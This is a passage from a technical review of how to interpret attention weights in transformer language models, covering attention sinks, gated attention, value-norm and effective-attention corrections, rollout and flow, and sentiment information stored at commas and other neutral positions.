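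Barbero and colleagues first changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the start token. But Gemma was trained with a start token, so removing it may simply break the model. In a small model that they trained with a fixed start token, removing the token raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

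A better test compared models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same amount of text in passages of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token passages and became more common as training passages got longer. Barbero and colleagues predicted this trend, but the need for a no-op alone could also produce it, because longer passages contain more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid.

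The effect of model size is less certain. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the start token at least 0.8 of their attention was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues compared five model families with a threshold of 0.3 and saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia. There is strong evidence that attention sinks let heads do nothing. It is plausible that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, but this is harder to separate from the simpler explanation.

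### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a proper off switch should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$o'_i=g_i\,o_i,\qquad g_i=\sigma(w\cdot x_i)$$

Here *x* is the normalised residual-stream vector at the attending position, *w* is a set of learned numbers for that head, and σ is the sigmoid. A gate near 0 reduces the head's output at that position to almost nothing. In the most effective version, each entry of the output has its own gate.

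Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, one gate per entry | 4.8% | 94 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Head output, same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
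| Head output, same gates for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Head output, gates never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

Only the gates that could turn off each head separately, depending on the attending token, nearly removed the sink. This fits the no-op explanation well. Gates that could not fall below 0.5 left the sink almost as strong as before, presumably because they could never turn a head off. The best gate also improved the model's predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

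The table also complicates the account based on massive activations. Gating the value vectors removed most of these activations, but the first token still got 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model can have sinks without massive activations.

The softmax layers of Qwen3.5 already have gates, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from models with at most 15 billion parameters, texts of at most 128,000 tokens, and a different architecture from those now in use.

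An attention map from a gated model looks much cleaner but is no easier to interpret. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate acts after the softmax and does not change the attention weights. A head could therefore give "painful" a weight of 0.57 and still pass on almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed.

In fact, an empty sink and a gate can do exactly the same thing. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a sink that has a learned logit *b* and no value vector. With *Z* for the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary logits, the weight on each ordinary token becomes

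$$\tilde a_{ij}=g_i\,a_{ij},\qquad g_i=\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{b}}$$

In the worked example, *Z* is 12.98 and *b* is 4.0, so the gate is 0.19, and 0.57 × 0.19 gives the 0.11 in the table. The raw weight on "painful" is therefore the product of its share among the real words (0.57) and how active the head is at this position (0.19). A gated model with the same output would show 0.57 on its attention map, with the 0.19 in a separate gate.

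### Weight times length

The norm-based measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed allows for nearly empty value vectors by multiplying the weight by the length of the transformed value vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}v_j\rVert=a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Suppose the start token's vector has a length of 0.1, the vector for "painful" has a length of 5, and the vectors for "The", "ending" and "was" each have a length of 1. The start token then contributes 0.08, "painful" contributes 0.55, and the other three contribute 0.04 or less each. So "painful" contributes nearly seven times as much as the start token, even though its attention weight is less than a seventh as large.

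Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. BERT's separator, opening marker, full stops and commas all had large weights but generally small contributions. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the positions with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for punctuation and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore offset large weights mostly for tokens with little meaning. Among ordinary words, vector length typically varies by about 22% around a head's average, but this variation is almost unrelated to weight.

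They also tested the measure against word alignments made by people. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that received the most attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they used the weight alone and 25.0% when they multiplied the weight by the vector's length, averaged over five training runs. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence marker, which often had a large weight but a short vector. An established alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

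Vision-language models suggest more directly that a token can receive a lot of attention without having much influence on the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks that had formed on parts of the image. In models that use full attention throughout, the attention moved to a sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

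Length is still a crude measure of influence because it ignores direction, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights include. For example, length doesn't distinguish "painful" from "joyful" if both have a length of 5.

### Effective attention

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a different reason to distrust raw weights. If a text has more tokens than a value vector has independent entries, many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 such entries, so in a text of 512 tokens the weights can vary in at least 448 independent directions without changing the head's output.

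Different attention weights can give the same output. For example, suppose three tokens have value vectors with one entry each, and the values are 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so nobody could tell from the output which set the head had used.

Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into two parts:

$$a=a^{\parallel}+a^{\perp},\qquad \sum_j a^{\parallel}_j v_j=0$$

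The first part has no effect on the output. The second, at right angles to it, is the effective attention. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which again gives an output of 2. When Brunner and colleagues applied the method to BERT, the peaks of attention to separators in the middle layers and to punctuation in the last layers disappeared.

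Effective attention need not sum to 1, as the example shows, and it can be negative. If the first token's value were −1 instead of 1, weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give that token an effective attention of −0.14. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that such numbers are hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues knew that effective attention could be negative and suggested that the sign might be informative. They also proved that alternative weights exist even among sets of positive numbers that sum to 1.

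*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) questions whether all of these alternatives should count. It adds the condition that a head must be able to produce the weights from its own queries and keys. Many sets of weights that give the right output may fail this condition.

A more basic problem is that effective attention depends only on the output and the value vectors. In the example, the third token has the largest effective attention, 0.43, even when the head gave it a weight of 0. The measure therefore does not reliably show where a head attended. It describes the smallest set of weights that would have produced the same output.

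Effective attention is also less useful for short texts. In BERT, it is generally identical to raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, so the start token in the five-token example would keep its weight of 0.81 however short its value vector was. Kobayashi and colleagues note that their own measure does not have this limit.

### Position and frequency

Sinks are not the only reason for a weight to be high or low regardless of meaning. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out how much of GPT-2's first-layer attention comes from the tokens themselves and how much from their positions. This is possible because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector *p* to each token's embedding *e* before the first layer. Multiplying out the match between query and key gives six terms:

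$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_iWe_j^{\top}+p_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWp_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,e_j^{\top}+b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

*W* combines the head's query and key matrices, *b* comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and σ measures the spread of a vector's entries, which the model divides by when it normalises the vector. The formula omits the usual division by the square root of *d*. Only the first term compares one token with another, and the last two do not depend on the attending token.

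The two terms that involve only positions are larger for nearby tokens. Together they predict that most attention goes to the last few positions, whatever the words are. Kamoda and colleagues checked this on web text and found that head 7 closely followed the prediction. Head 1 instead attended mostly to the current position, because its first term gives very high scores to identical tokens.

The position vectors also help to create a sink. The first position's vector has an unusually large spread. Its score is negative before normalisation, and dividing it by this large spread brings it closer to zero, and so above the other scores. In long texts, nearby tokens can score higher.

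Token frequency affects attention through the term *b e*<sub>j</sub>, which raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount. The term's rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rare tokens tend to start with higher logits. If 1.0 of the 2.0 logit for "painful" came from its rarity, removing that 1.0 would lower its weight from 0.57 to 0.33, with the start token excluded from both figures.

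This is compatible with the very weak link between frequency and attention weight that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. Kamoda and colleagues measured one part of the logit in single heads of the first layer, while Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the final weights over all heads, so opposite tendencies in different heads could have cancelled out.

Even the term that compares tokens measures more than meaning. In head 7, it gives "iens" a strong match with "sap" because GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into those two pieces. Tokens that often follow one another in web text generally got high scores in this head. These matches help the model reassemble words before it can use their meaning.

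These results cover one layer of a small, old model. Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and leave out the constant that *b* comes from, so they can't have the same frequency term. They may learn a similar preference in some other way.

### Correcting the weights

Before comparing the attention that words receive, an analyst should find the model's attention sinks. The first token is often a sink, but separators, full stops and line breaks can be too. A position that keeps its large weight when the words around it change at random is a good candidate.

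The simplest correction is to leave out the sinks and rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of BERT exclude special tokens. In the worked example, rescaling restores the weight of 0.57 exactly. But it hides how active the head is, since a head that gave the start token 0.99 and "painful" 0.0057 would also get a rescaled weight of 0.57. It is therefore best to report the rescaled weight together with the share of attention that did not go to a sink, which is 0.19 in the worked example and 0.01 for the second head.

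Rescaling assumes that the sink passes on nothing important. That assumption is fairly safe for a fixed start token in a GPT-style model, because the token can't attend to the text after it and so can't contain information about it. The assumption is less safe for a separator in BERT, which can attend in both directions, or for a sink in the middle of a text. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that some sinks hold global information that affects a model's output. Measuring the length of the sink's value vector is a quick check, though a short vector with a weight of 0.81 may still have some effect.

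Comparing logits also avoids the problem. The difference between the logits of "painful" and "The" is 1.0 with or without the start token. Using "The" as a reference assumes that its logit stays the same across texts, which the analyst has to check.

Claims about a token's influence need to use its attention weight multiplied by the norm (length) of its value vector, after applying the gate in a gated model. This assumes that vectors with larger norms matter more and that the vectors don't cancel each other out. Effective attention is worth adding only when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions, and mainly as a warning that different weights could have had the same effect.

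Position and frequency are harder to correct for afterwards. A regression can adjust for both, but it assumes that their effects add up, which is more reasonable for logits than for weights. Adjusting for frequency may also remove some of the attention that "painful" gets because of its meaning, since rare words often have more specific meanings than common ones. Comparing "painful" with a neutral word matched for position and frequency, such as "gradual", avoids having to estimate either effect.

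## Does attention to a position still mean attention to the word written there?

A head that attends heavily to a comma may be doing nothing, as with an attention sink, or it may be collecting information the comma's vector has gained from earlier words. Before the first layer, that vector contains only the comma's embedding and, in some models, its position. Each attention layer then adds a weighted sum of value vectors from other positions. If a head in layer 1 attends from the comma to "awful" in "The acting was awful, so we left", the comma's vector will then contain some of the model's information about "awful". A head in layer 2 can get this information by attending to the comma, and its attention map will show a high weight on the comma and perhaps a low one on "awful".

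Attention maps usually label each position with its original word, even in later layers. Brunner and colleagues list many studies, including the papers that introduced the transformer and BERT, that treat attention between positions as attention between words without justifying it. The assumption is safe in layer 1. In later layers, whether it is safe depends on how much information about the original word remains at the position and how much has come from other positions.

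### How much of the original word remains

Brunner and colleagues tested whether the vector at a position in BERT still identifies the token that entered there, using 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover the input vector from the vector at the same position. They counted a token as identified if the recovered vector was closer to the correct input vector than to any other in the same text. Even in the last layer, this method identified 93% of the tokens. Without a trained map, the vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4, and the success rate fell steadily after that.

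The 93% slightly overstates how often the word survives. The map only had to pick the right token from a few dozen, and BERT's input vectors also include the position, which could have helped. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much, because earlier research found that BERT discards most positional information after layer 3.

A vector can identify its original word and still consist mostly of other material. To estimate the mixture, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input:

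$$c_{ij}=\frac{\left\lVert \partial x_i/\partial e_j\right\rVert}{\sum_m\left\lVert \partial x_i/\partial e_m\right\rVert}$$

Here *e* is an input vector, *x* is the vector at position *i* after some layer, and *c* is the share of the response that comes from input *j*. A position's own word contributed a median of 30.6% of the response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. It was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but another word contributed more at 18% of positions in the sixth layer and 30% in the last two.

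These shares measure sensitivity, so 10.7% doesn't mean that a tenth of the vector's content is the original word. The word's share is still well above the 1.7% that each of the 58 tokens would get in an even split. But most of the sensitivity is to context, mainly nearby words, and a late head that attends to the position of "painful" takes in that context too.

BERT may preserve the identity of each word unusually well, because it is trained to recover words from their positions. GPT-style models are trained to predict the next word, so their training does less to preserve the current one. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared the two kinds of training by following many occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" through the layers. The four words became mixed up in the model trained to predict the next word, but became distinct again in the model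 trained to fill in hidden words.

More recent models lose information about the written token more sharply at certain positions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy dropped steeply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens as it builds a representation of the whole word. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, the last of which is "astern". If they are right, a head in a later layer that attends to "astern" is attending to "northeastern", and one that attends to "Wars" may be attending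 to *Star Wars*.

Information about the lost tokens is hard to read but probably still present in the hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method for recovering the exact input text from a GPT-style model's hidden states. The method relies on a proof that different texts never produce the same states, which holds under conditions that GPT-2 meets, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). But the proof doesn't address which information the value matrix picks out, and what an attention weight passes on depends on that. Two hidden states can differ by a tiny amount that identifies the text but has no effect on any attention head.

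### Following attention back through the layers

If a position holds a mixture, one remedy is to trace the mixture back to the original words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to do this using only the attention weights.

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and its input has three positions: "awful", the comma after it, and the last token. In layer 1, the comma gives 0.7 of its attention to "awful" and 0.3 to itself, while each of the other two attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.8 to the comma, 0.1 to "awful" and 0.1 to itself. On an attention map of layer 2, "awful" would seem to hardly matter, with a weight of 0.10.

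Multiplying the weights along each path gives a different result. The path through the comma contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the direct path contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, for a total of 0.66. Layer-wise attention tracing, the method used in the early sentiment studies, multiplies the weights in the same way and leaves out the residual connection.

Attention rollout, the first of the two methods, includes the residual connection by assuming that it counts exactly as much as attention does:

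$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 M^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R^{(l)}=A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(1)}=A^{(1)}$$

*M* is the table of a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and *I* is a table in which every position attends only to itself. *R* gives the score of each original token at each position. In the example, the comma's weight on "awful" in layer 1 drops to 0.35. In layer 2, the last token's weights are now 0.40 on the comma, 0.05 on "awful" and 0.55 on itself. The score for "awful" at the last token is therefore 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.19.

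Attention flow, the second method, treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. It asks how much could flow from a later position *s* back to an input token *t*:

$$\max_f\sum_v f_{sv}\quad\text{where}\quad 0\le f_{uv}\le A_{uv}\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_u f_{uv}=\sum_w f_{vw}\ \text{ for } v\ne s,t$$

No link can carry more than its capacity, and the flow into each intermediate position must equal the flow out of it. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link. The path through the comma carries 0.35 and the direct path carries 0.05, so "awful" scores 0.40.

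| Method | "awful" | Comma | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Layers multiplied | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The flow scores add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's score separately, as if the whole network were available to that token.

The four scores for "awful" range from 0.10 to 0.66, although all are computed from the same attention weights, because they rest on different assumptions about the rest of the model. The most arbitrary assumption is rollout's equal split between the residual connection and attention. If the residual connection counted for 0.8 and attention for 0.2, the rollout score would fall from 0.19 to 0.04. The right proportion depends on the sizes of the vectors, which vary by layer and position. Under the equal split,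 at least half of every position's score must belong to its own word after one layer, whereas Brunner and colleagues found a median of 30.6% in BERT. The two quantities aren't the same, but the gap gives little reason to trust the equal split. None of the four scores uses the value vectors or the feed-forward parts of the model.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small transformer, with 6 layers of 8 heads, that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, this measure of importance had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, reached 0.69, about as high as rollout and flow in the last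 layer.

The results for sentiment were much worse. In a small version of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three correlations are too low to be useful, and they come from only 100 examples.

Rollout can also pick out the wrong word. When BERT filled in the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of ___ love", it gave "her" the higher probability, but raw attention and rollout both pointed to "John", while flow pointed to "Mary". Abnar explains that rollout multiplies the weights, which exaggerates differences between words and can magnify errors in its approximations.

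Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout and flow for models that attend in both directions. In a GPT-style model, both scores favour early tokens regardless of content, and they recommend correcting for this first. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models. On a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention weights and observes the effect on the output. The study left out flow because it was too slow for large models. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed for rollout by about 4 and for flow by about 16.

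Researchers still use rollout, but some now make more modest claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention connects positions, and explicitly not as an account of how the hidden states change. That seems the right way to use it. Rollout can suggest that information from "awful" reached the last token through the comma, but an intervention is needed to test whether it did.

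### A direction for sentiment

The best evidence that commas carry the meaning of other words comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. To follow sentiment from one position to another, they needed to measure it in any vector. They used short invented film reviews that describe the movie with an adjective such as "incredible", give the writer's reaction with a verb such as "enjoyed", and break off after "Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, the adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative. The simplest of their five methods finds a sentiment direction by subtracting the average vector at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones. How far a vector extends along this direction shows how positive or negative it is.

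In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods produced similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Tigges and colleagues then applied these directions to ordinary web text and took the tokens with the most extreme values. The directions' classification of these tokens as positive or negative matched GPT-4's in 78% to 89% of cases.

To test whether models use the direction, they patched only the part of a vector that lies along it:

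$$x'=x-(x\cdot d)\,d+(x_{\text{new}}\cdot d)\,d$$

Here *d* is the sentiment direction, with length 1, and *x*<sub>new</sub> comes from a text with the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, patching a single layer this way reversed 53.5% of the model's sentiment classifications of phrases from real film reviews when *d* was found by a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect. Directions from four simpler methods reversed 12% to 17%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search method may overfit or push the model into unusual states, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but all five directions had a clearly larger effect than the random one.

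The direction also shows that attention to an emotional word can mean different things in different layers. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the vectors at "fail" and "doubt" start out negative along it in GPT-2 small and become positive a few layers later. Tigges and colleagues compared the first and tenth layers on 27 examples of negation. The sign flipped in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. A head in layer 10 that attends to "doubt" is therefore likely to receive positive sentiment, even though the attention map shows a negative word.

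Attention and the feed-forward parts seem to produce this change together. One early head attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". A unit in a later feed-forward part then responds to "hesitate" only after a negation. Tigges and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal and did not work out the whole mechanism.

### Sentiment gathered at names and commas

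Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of nine attention heads. They started with the heads whose output most affected the final answer, then looked for earlier heads that fed into them. They interpreted the attention patterns partly with the norm-based measure, which discounts sinks.

Three heads in layers 6 and 7 attend from "movie" in the unfinished conclusion to the adjective and the verb, and write the sentiment of those two words into the vector at "movie". Later heads attend from the last token to collect this sentiment. Two attend mainly to "movie", one to both "movie" and the adjective, and three mainly to the adjective and verb. The model therefore uses both the original words and a copy of their sentiment stored at "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own.

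The route through "movie" has a fairly weak effect in this task. Patching the two main heads that write to "movie", through the heads that read from it, changed the model's preference between positive and negative words by 7% and 4%. The sentiment direction doesn't explain the whole circuit. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of the answers, but patching only along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3%.

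Information stored at other positions mattered more in a task with two people. In the prompt, one person hates parties and the other, Jack, loves them. They were invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very", which Pythia-2.8b has to complete with "excited" or "nervous". The most important heads at the last token attended most to the repeated name or to "feels". Those two positions attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". An attention map for the last token alone would show a name and a neutral verb but miss the preference, which was two steps of attention away.

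Tigges and colleagues tested the commas by swapping their value vectors with those from a prompt in which the preferences were reversed. They froze all the attention weights so that the model could not shift attention away from the altered commas. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 37%. Swapping only the phrases before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping both reduced it by 75%. The commas carried about as much of the usable information as the phrases they followed. Because the weights stayed the same, the difference between loving and hating parties must have passed through the value vectors.

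The model relied more on punctuation as the distance between the preferences and the rest of the story grew. With full stops instead of commas, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no text came in between. The ratio was 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens in between and 1.15 with 22. This is only a first result on artificial stories, but it suggests that raw attention to emotional words may be least informative in long texts.

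The last experiment used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues kept reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, while guessing would give 50%. They then removed the sentiment direction from different positions in every layer.

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Loss of above-chance accuracy | Fall in the model's preference for the right answer |
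|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |

Commas alone accounted for nearly half of the drop in accuracy, even though nobody had selected reviews whose commas followed emotional phrases. They accounted for only a quarter of the change in the model's preference, a measure that also reflects changes too small to reverse a verdict. Removing random directions from every token changed either measure by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that commas matter, but "nearly half" is the higher estimate of their share.

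Replacing the entire comma vectors with an average lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 19 points. So most of what the commas supplied for this task seems to have been sentiment.

Models differ in how much information they store at punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set either the punctuation or everything else to zero, one layer at a time. Full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good performance in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. The question mark's importance in late layers is unsurprising, because it ends the prompt, where a GPT-style model normally produces its answer.

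A cleaner test replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another puzzle, then asked about that puzzle's facts. In DeepSeek, the share of answers consistent with the replacement vector rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fell. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma showed almost no effect. A high weight on a full stop may therefore mean attention to the preceding sentence in one model but not in another.

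### Emotion at neutral positions in a larger model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion word, such as "happy" or "desperate".

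These emotion vectors are often active where the text has no emotion. The clearest case is the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. On eight prompts, their activity at this colon correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 at the full stop near the end of the user's message. The user's emotion often differed from the tone of the reply, as when someone cheerfully announced a dangerous plan. A head that attends to the colon could therefore pick up the tone of the coming reply, which no word in the prompt expresses.

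Ordinary words also take on emotion from their context. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages, one saying a marriage had been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". Both ended with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, activity along the "happy" vector differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all in the shared sentence. In late layers, some of the difference persisted through the words about the party. An attention head in a late layer that attends to "party" would therefore receive different information in the two messages.

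Negation again changed the activity at the emotion word. In early layers, the activity was similar whether the text said someone was "feeling" or "not feeling" the emotion, but in late layers it fell almost to zero for the negated version. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active at the later reference, mainly in the later layers. Attention to a word like "her" could therefore pick up the information that the friend it refers to is calm.

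Attention is the obvious way for information about emotion to reach these positions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that tracked a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant at that moment, but found no convincing one. A probe they trained to find it did well on test dialogues, but in natural documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that the model may instead store information about the emotion in the keys and values of earlier positions and retrieve it through attention when needed. Confirming this hypothesis would require knocking out or patching particular attention links.

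*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether emotion vectors of this kind represent emotions or only the vocabulary around them. It repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. Directions taken from stories did better than directions taken from the emotion words alone, but the words alone accounted for most of the result.

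This weakens the claim that success at recognising emotions in stories shows a deep understanding of them. It doesn't explain the results at particular positions. A static vector for a colon, or for "party", is the same in every text, so any difference there must come from context. Static vectors also can't explain why adding the emotion vectors to Claude's activations changed its choices between activities.

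### One direction does not hold all of the sentiment

Removing a single sentiment direction from the commas assumes this direction captures the sentiment they carry. Tigges and colleagues suspected the direction they found might combine several more specific ones. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, examined what one direction leaves out. They took 221 simple events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and had GPT-4o describe each with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles. Four styles differed in tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained) and four in intended reader, from specialists to children.

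For each pair of texts, they subtracted the vector *h* of the negative version from that of the positive one. They averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared direction *B*, with length 1, then removed it from each individual difference:

$$\Delta=h(x^{+})-h(x^{-}),\qquad R=\Delta-(\Delta\cdot B)\,B$$

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average difference for new events pointed almost exactly along the shared direction (a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975). But removing that direction from a typical individual difference left 83% to 91% of its length. These results can both hold because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one event or style.

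The remainder is not all sentiment, since the positive and negative texts also use different words, but some of it does follow style. Du and colleagues could identify a text's tone or type of reader from it more often than with shuffled labels. The signal was clearer in the vector at the last token than in an average over all tokens. The last token in the example sentences is a full stop, so the vector there seems to carry information about how the sentence expressed its sentiment as well as whether it was positive.

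Du and colleagues also erased the directions for tone and reader from the remainder. This reduced their measures of style far more than erasing random directions did, but the reduction shows only that they had located the information. To test whether a model can use that information, they added tone directions to Llama's activations as it generated text. In blind comparisons with controls, GPT-4o chose the altered text as the better match for the target tone 92.8% of the time. The altered texts kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 98.7% of cases.

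The study examined vectors rather than attention weights, but its findings affect how to interpret an attention weight on a full stop. A head could attend to the full stop for information about the sentiment, the tone or the intended reader, and the weight would look the same in each case. An experiment that removes only the shared sentiment direction could also miss some of the information the head passes on.

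## Is the signal the same across heads, contexts and training runs?

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that reliably attends to "painful". The finding applies to language models in general only if it also holds in other texts and other training runs. The finding is less important if the model works equally well without that head.

### Specialised heads and removable heads

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined the 48 encoder heads in each of several translation models and found three recognisable kinds. Positional heads gave their largest weight to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, more often than a rule based on typical distances would. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in a sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles,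 this head picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences, not counting sentences that contained only very common tokens.

None of these descriptions involves the meaning of words. The rare-word head might well attend to "excruciating", but probably because the word is rare, not because it expresses pain.

To find out which heads the models needed, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate, penalised open gates and continued training. One English-Russian model's BLEU score (a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations) fell by only 0.15 points after 38 of its 48 heads were removed. The model trained on subtitles lost 0.25 points with 4 heads left. The positional and syntactic heads were removed last. But the encoder could adapt as it lost heads, so the 38 heads may have been useful before the extra training.

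Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads without any retraining. In an English-French model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a significant difference when removed one at a time, and half of those removals improved the translations. When many heads were removed together, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply beyond that, so many heads are dispensable only as long as others remain.

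Averaging attention over heads is a problem because it counts removable heads as much as essential ones.

### Redundancy in current models

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) connect redundancy with attention sinks. They scored each head by the average weight it gives to the start token. In Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, they could remove any one high-scoring head with almost no effect on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, especially in Gemma, which has 272 heads, while the other two models each have over 1,000.

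They then removed the highest-scoring heads together. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

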